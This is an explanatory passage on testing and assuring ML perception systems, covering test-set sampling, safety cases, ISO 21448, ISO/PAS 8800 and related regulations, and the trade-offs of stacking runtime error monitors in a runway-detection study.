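Goldman and Tsotsos argue that most image test sets give no mathematical guarantee about the wider population, however many images they include, because their makers choose categories and then collect whatever pictures are convenient. Pollsters call this quota sampling. They discuss one exception, which is to collect every X-ray taken at a hospital over a year. If the images change little from year to year, this can serve as a random sample for that hospital. It does not represent any other hospital, which is the statistical reason for validating a model again at each site.

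Cheng and colleagues propose something similar for cars. A manufacturer could first sell the cameras as part of a driver-assistance feature and record data from the whole fleet for a year. Because people use driver assistance in all sorts of conditions, the recordings would include snow and other conditions outside the limits planned for automated driving. Engineers could then test whether the detector wrongly accepts those conditions before the company offers automated driving. The recordings would still miss anything that did not happen that year.

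### Safety cases and official rules

Since no single test can prove that a system is safe, developers assemble a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments. Developers start from the ways the system could hurt someone and derive requirements for each component, including the model and its monitors. Independent testers then check the model against its requirements. A safety case for the clinic's detector would have to include its miss rate, the kinds of scan used to test it, the time doctors need to review alarms, and the reasons to believe that other safeguards would catch the remaining errors.

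The safety case also has to stay valid after release. Hodge's group want the system to keep logging any evidence that contradicts the case. If the case is based on 25 alarms a day and the clinic gets 100, someone has to find out why and decide whether the case still holds.

The main international standard on this subject for cars is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022). It covers harm that a car can cause when nothing in it is broken, for example because it cannot perceive its surroundings correctly. It mentions machine learning as a technology for which such causes are especially relevant. Developers have to evaluate the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and the 2022 edition added a part on the period after customers start using the function. The standard also covers remote assistance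 that can lead to a hazard.

Under ISO 21448, developers assess the risk of the whole vehicle, so a detector's miss rate is at most one piece of evidence. They have to set a criterion for acceptable risk, and one of ISO's examples is a maximum accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics. Other standards cover some of the failures in the first table. Electronic faults, such as a broken camera, fall under the ISO 26262 series, and attacks on security weaknesses fall under ISO/SAE 21434. A company that follows only one of these standards can leave some causes of unsafe behaviour unaddressed, because the car may respond in the same unsafe way to a broken, dazzled or deceived camera.

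ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI components in more detail, including data quality, safety requirements, design measures that limit the effects of failures, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument. It gives guidance on defining the range of inputs, managing uncertainty, and choosing metrics and thresholds, all of which determine how a detector behaves. UL Solutions, which sells training in the standard, lists measures after deployment among the standard's subjects.

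Other rules call for similar evidence. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around a safety case. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance in use. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment, and providers to keep collecting performance data after sale. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

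### Are more layers worth it?

Every new layer has its own threshold, false alarms and bugs, and developers have to test it together with all the others. It may also need another sensor or a second network that runs on every image. If staff or drivers lose the system's help too often, they may switch it off and lose the protection of every layer.

The landing study shows how the price of an extra layer can rise. Starting with the feature monitor and adding the others one at a time gives these results per 1,000 pictures:

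| Monitor added | Extra errors caught | Extra correct answers lost | Correct answers lost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 40 | 66 | 1.7 |
| Domain | 34 | 137 | 4.0 |
| Image | 23 | 108 | 4.7 |

On these figures, the image monitor is worth adding if acting on a wrong runway position is more than 4.7 times as harmful as losing a correct one. That is plausible for a landing aircraft, as long as the crew or another instrument can take over when the system withholds its answer. But with all three monitors, the system withholds its answer on 41% of pictures, and each further loss probably does more harm as the gaps get longer.

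The usual reply to the objection is that a layer doesn't have to stop the system. A weak alarm could make a car leave a larger gap or move a scan up the doctor's list, and only a strong alarm, or two monitors in agreement, would trigger the more disruptive fallback. The simple domain and image monitors also save computation because they run before the network, which then doesn't have to process a picture that either of them has rejected. This doesn't reduce the loss of correct answers, though.

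Developers should also compare adding a new layer with spending the same effort on improving the model. If Dario's group had reduced the network's error rate from 20.2% to 10.5%, they would have left as many errors as the three monitors did, without losing any correct answers. They would still need a monitor for the noisiest pictures, where the network was wrong four times out of five.
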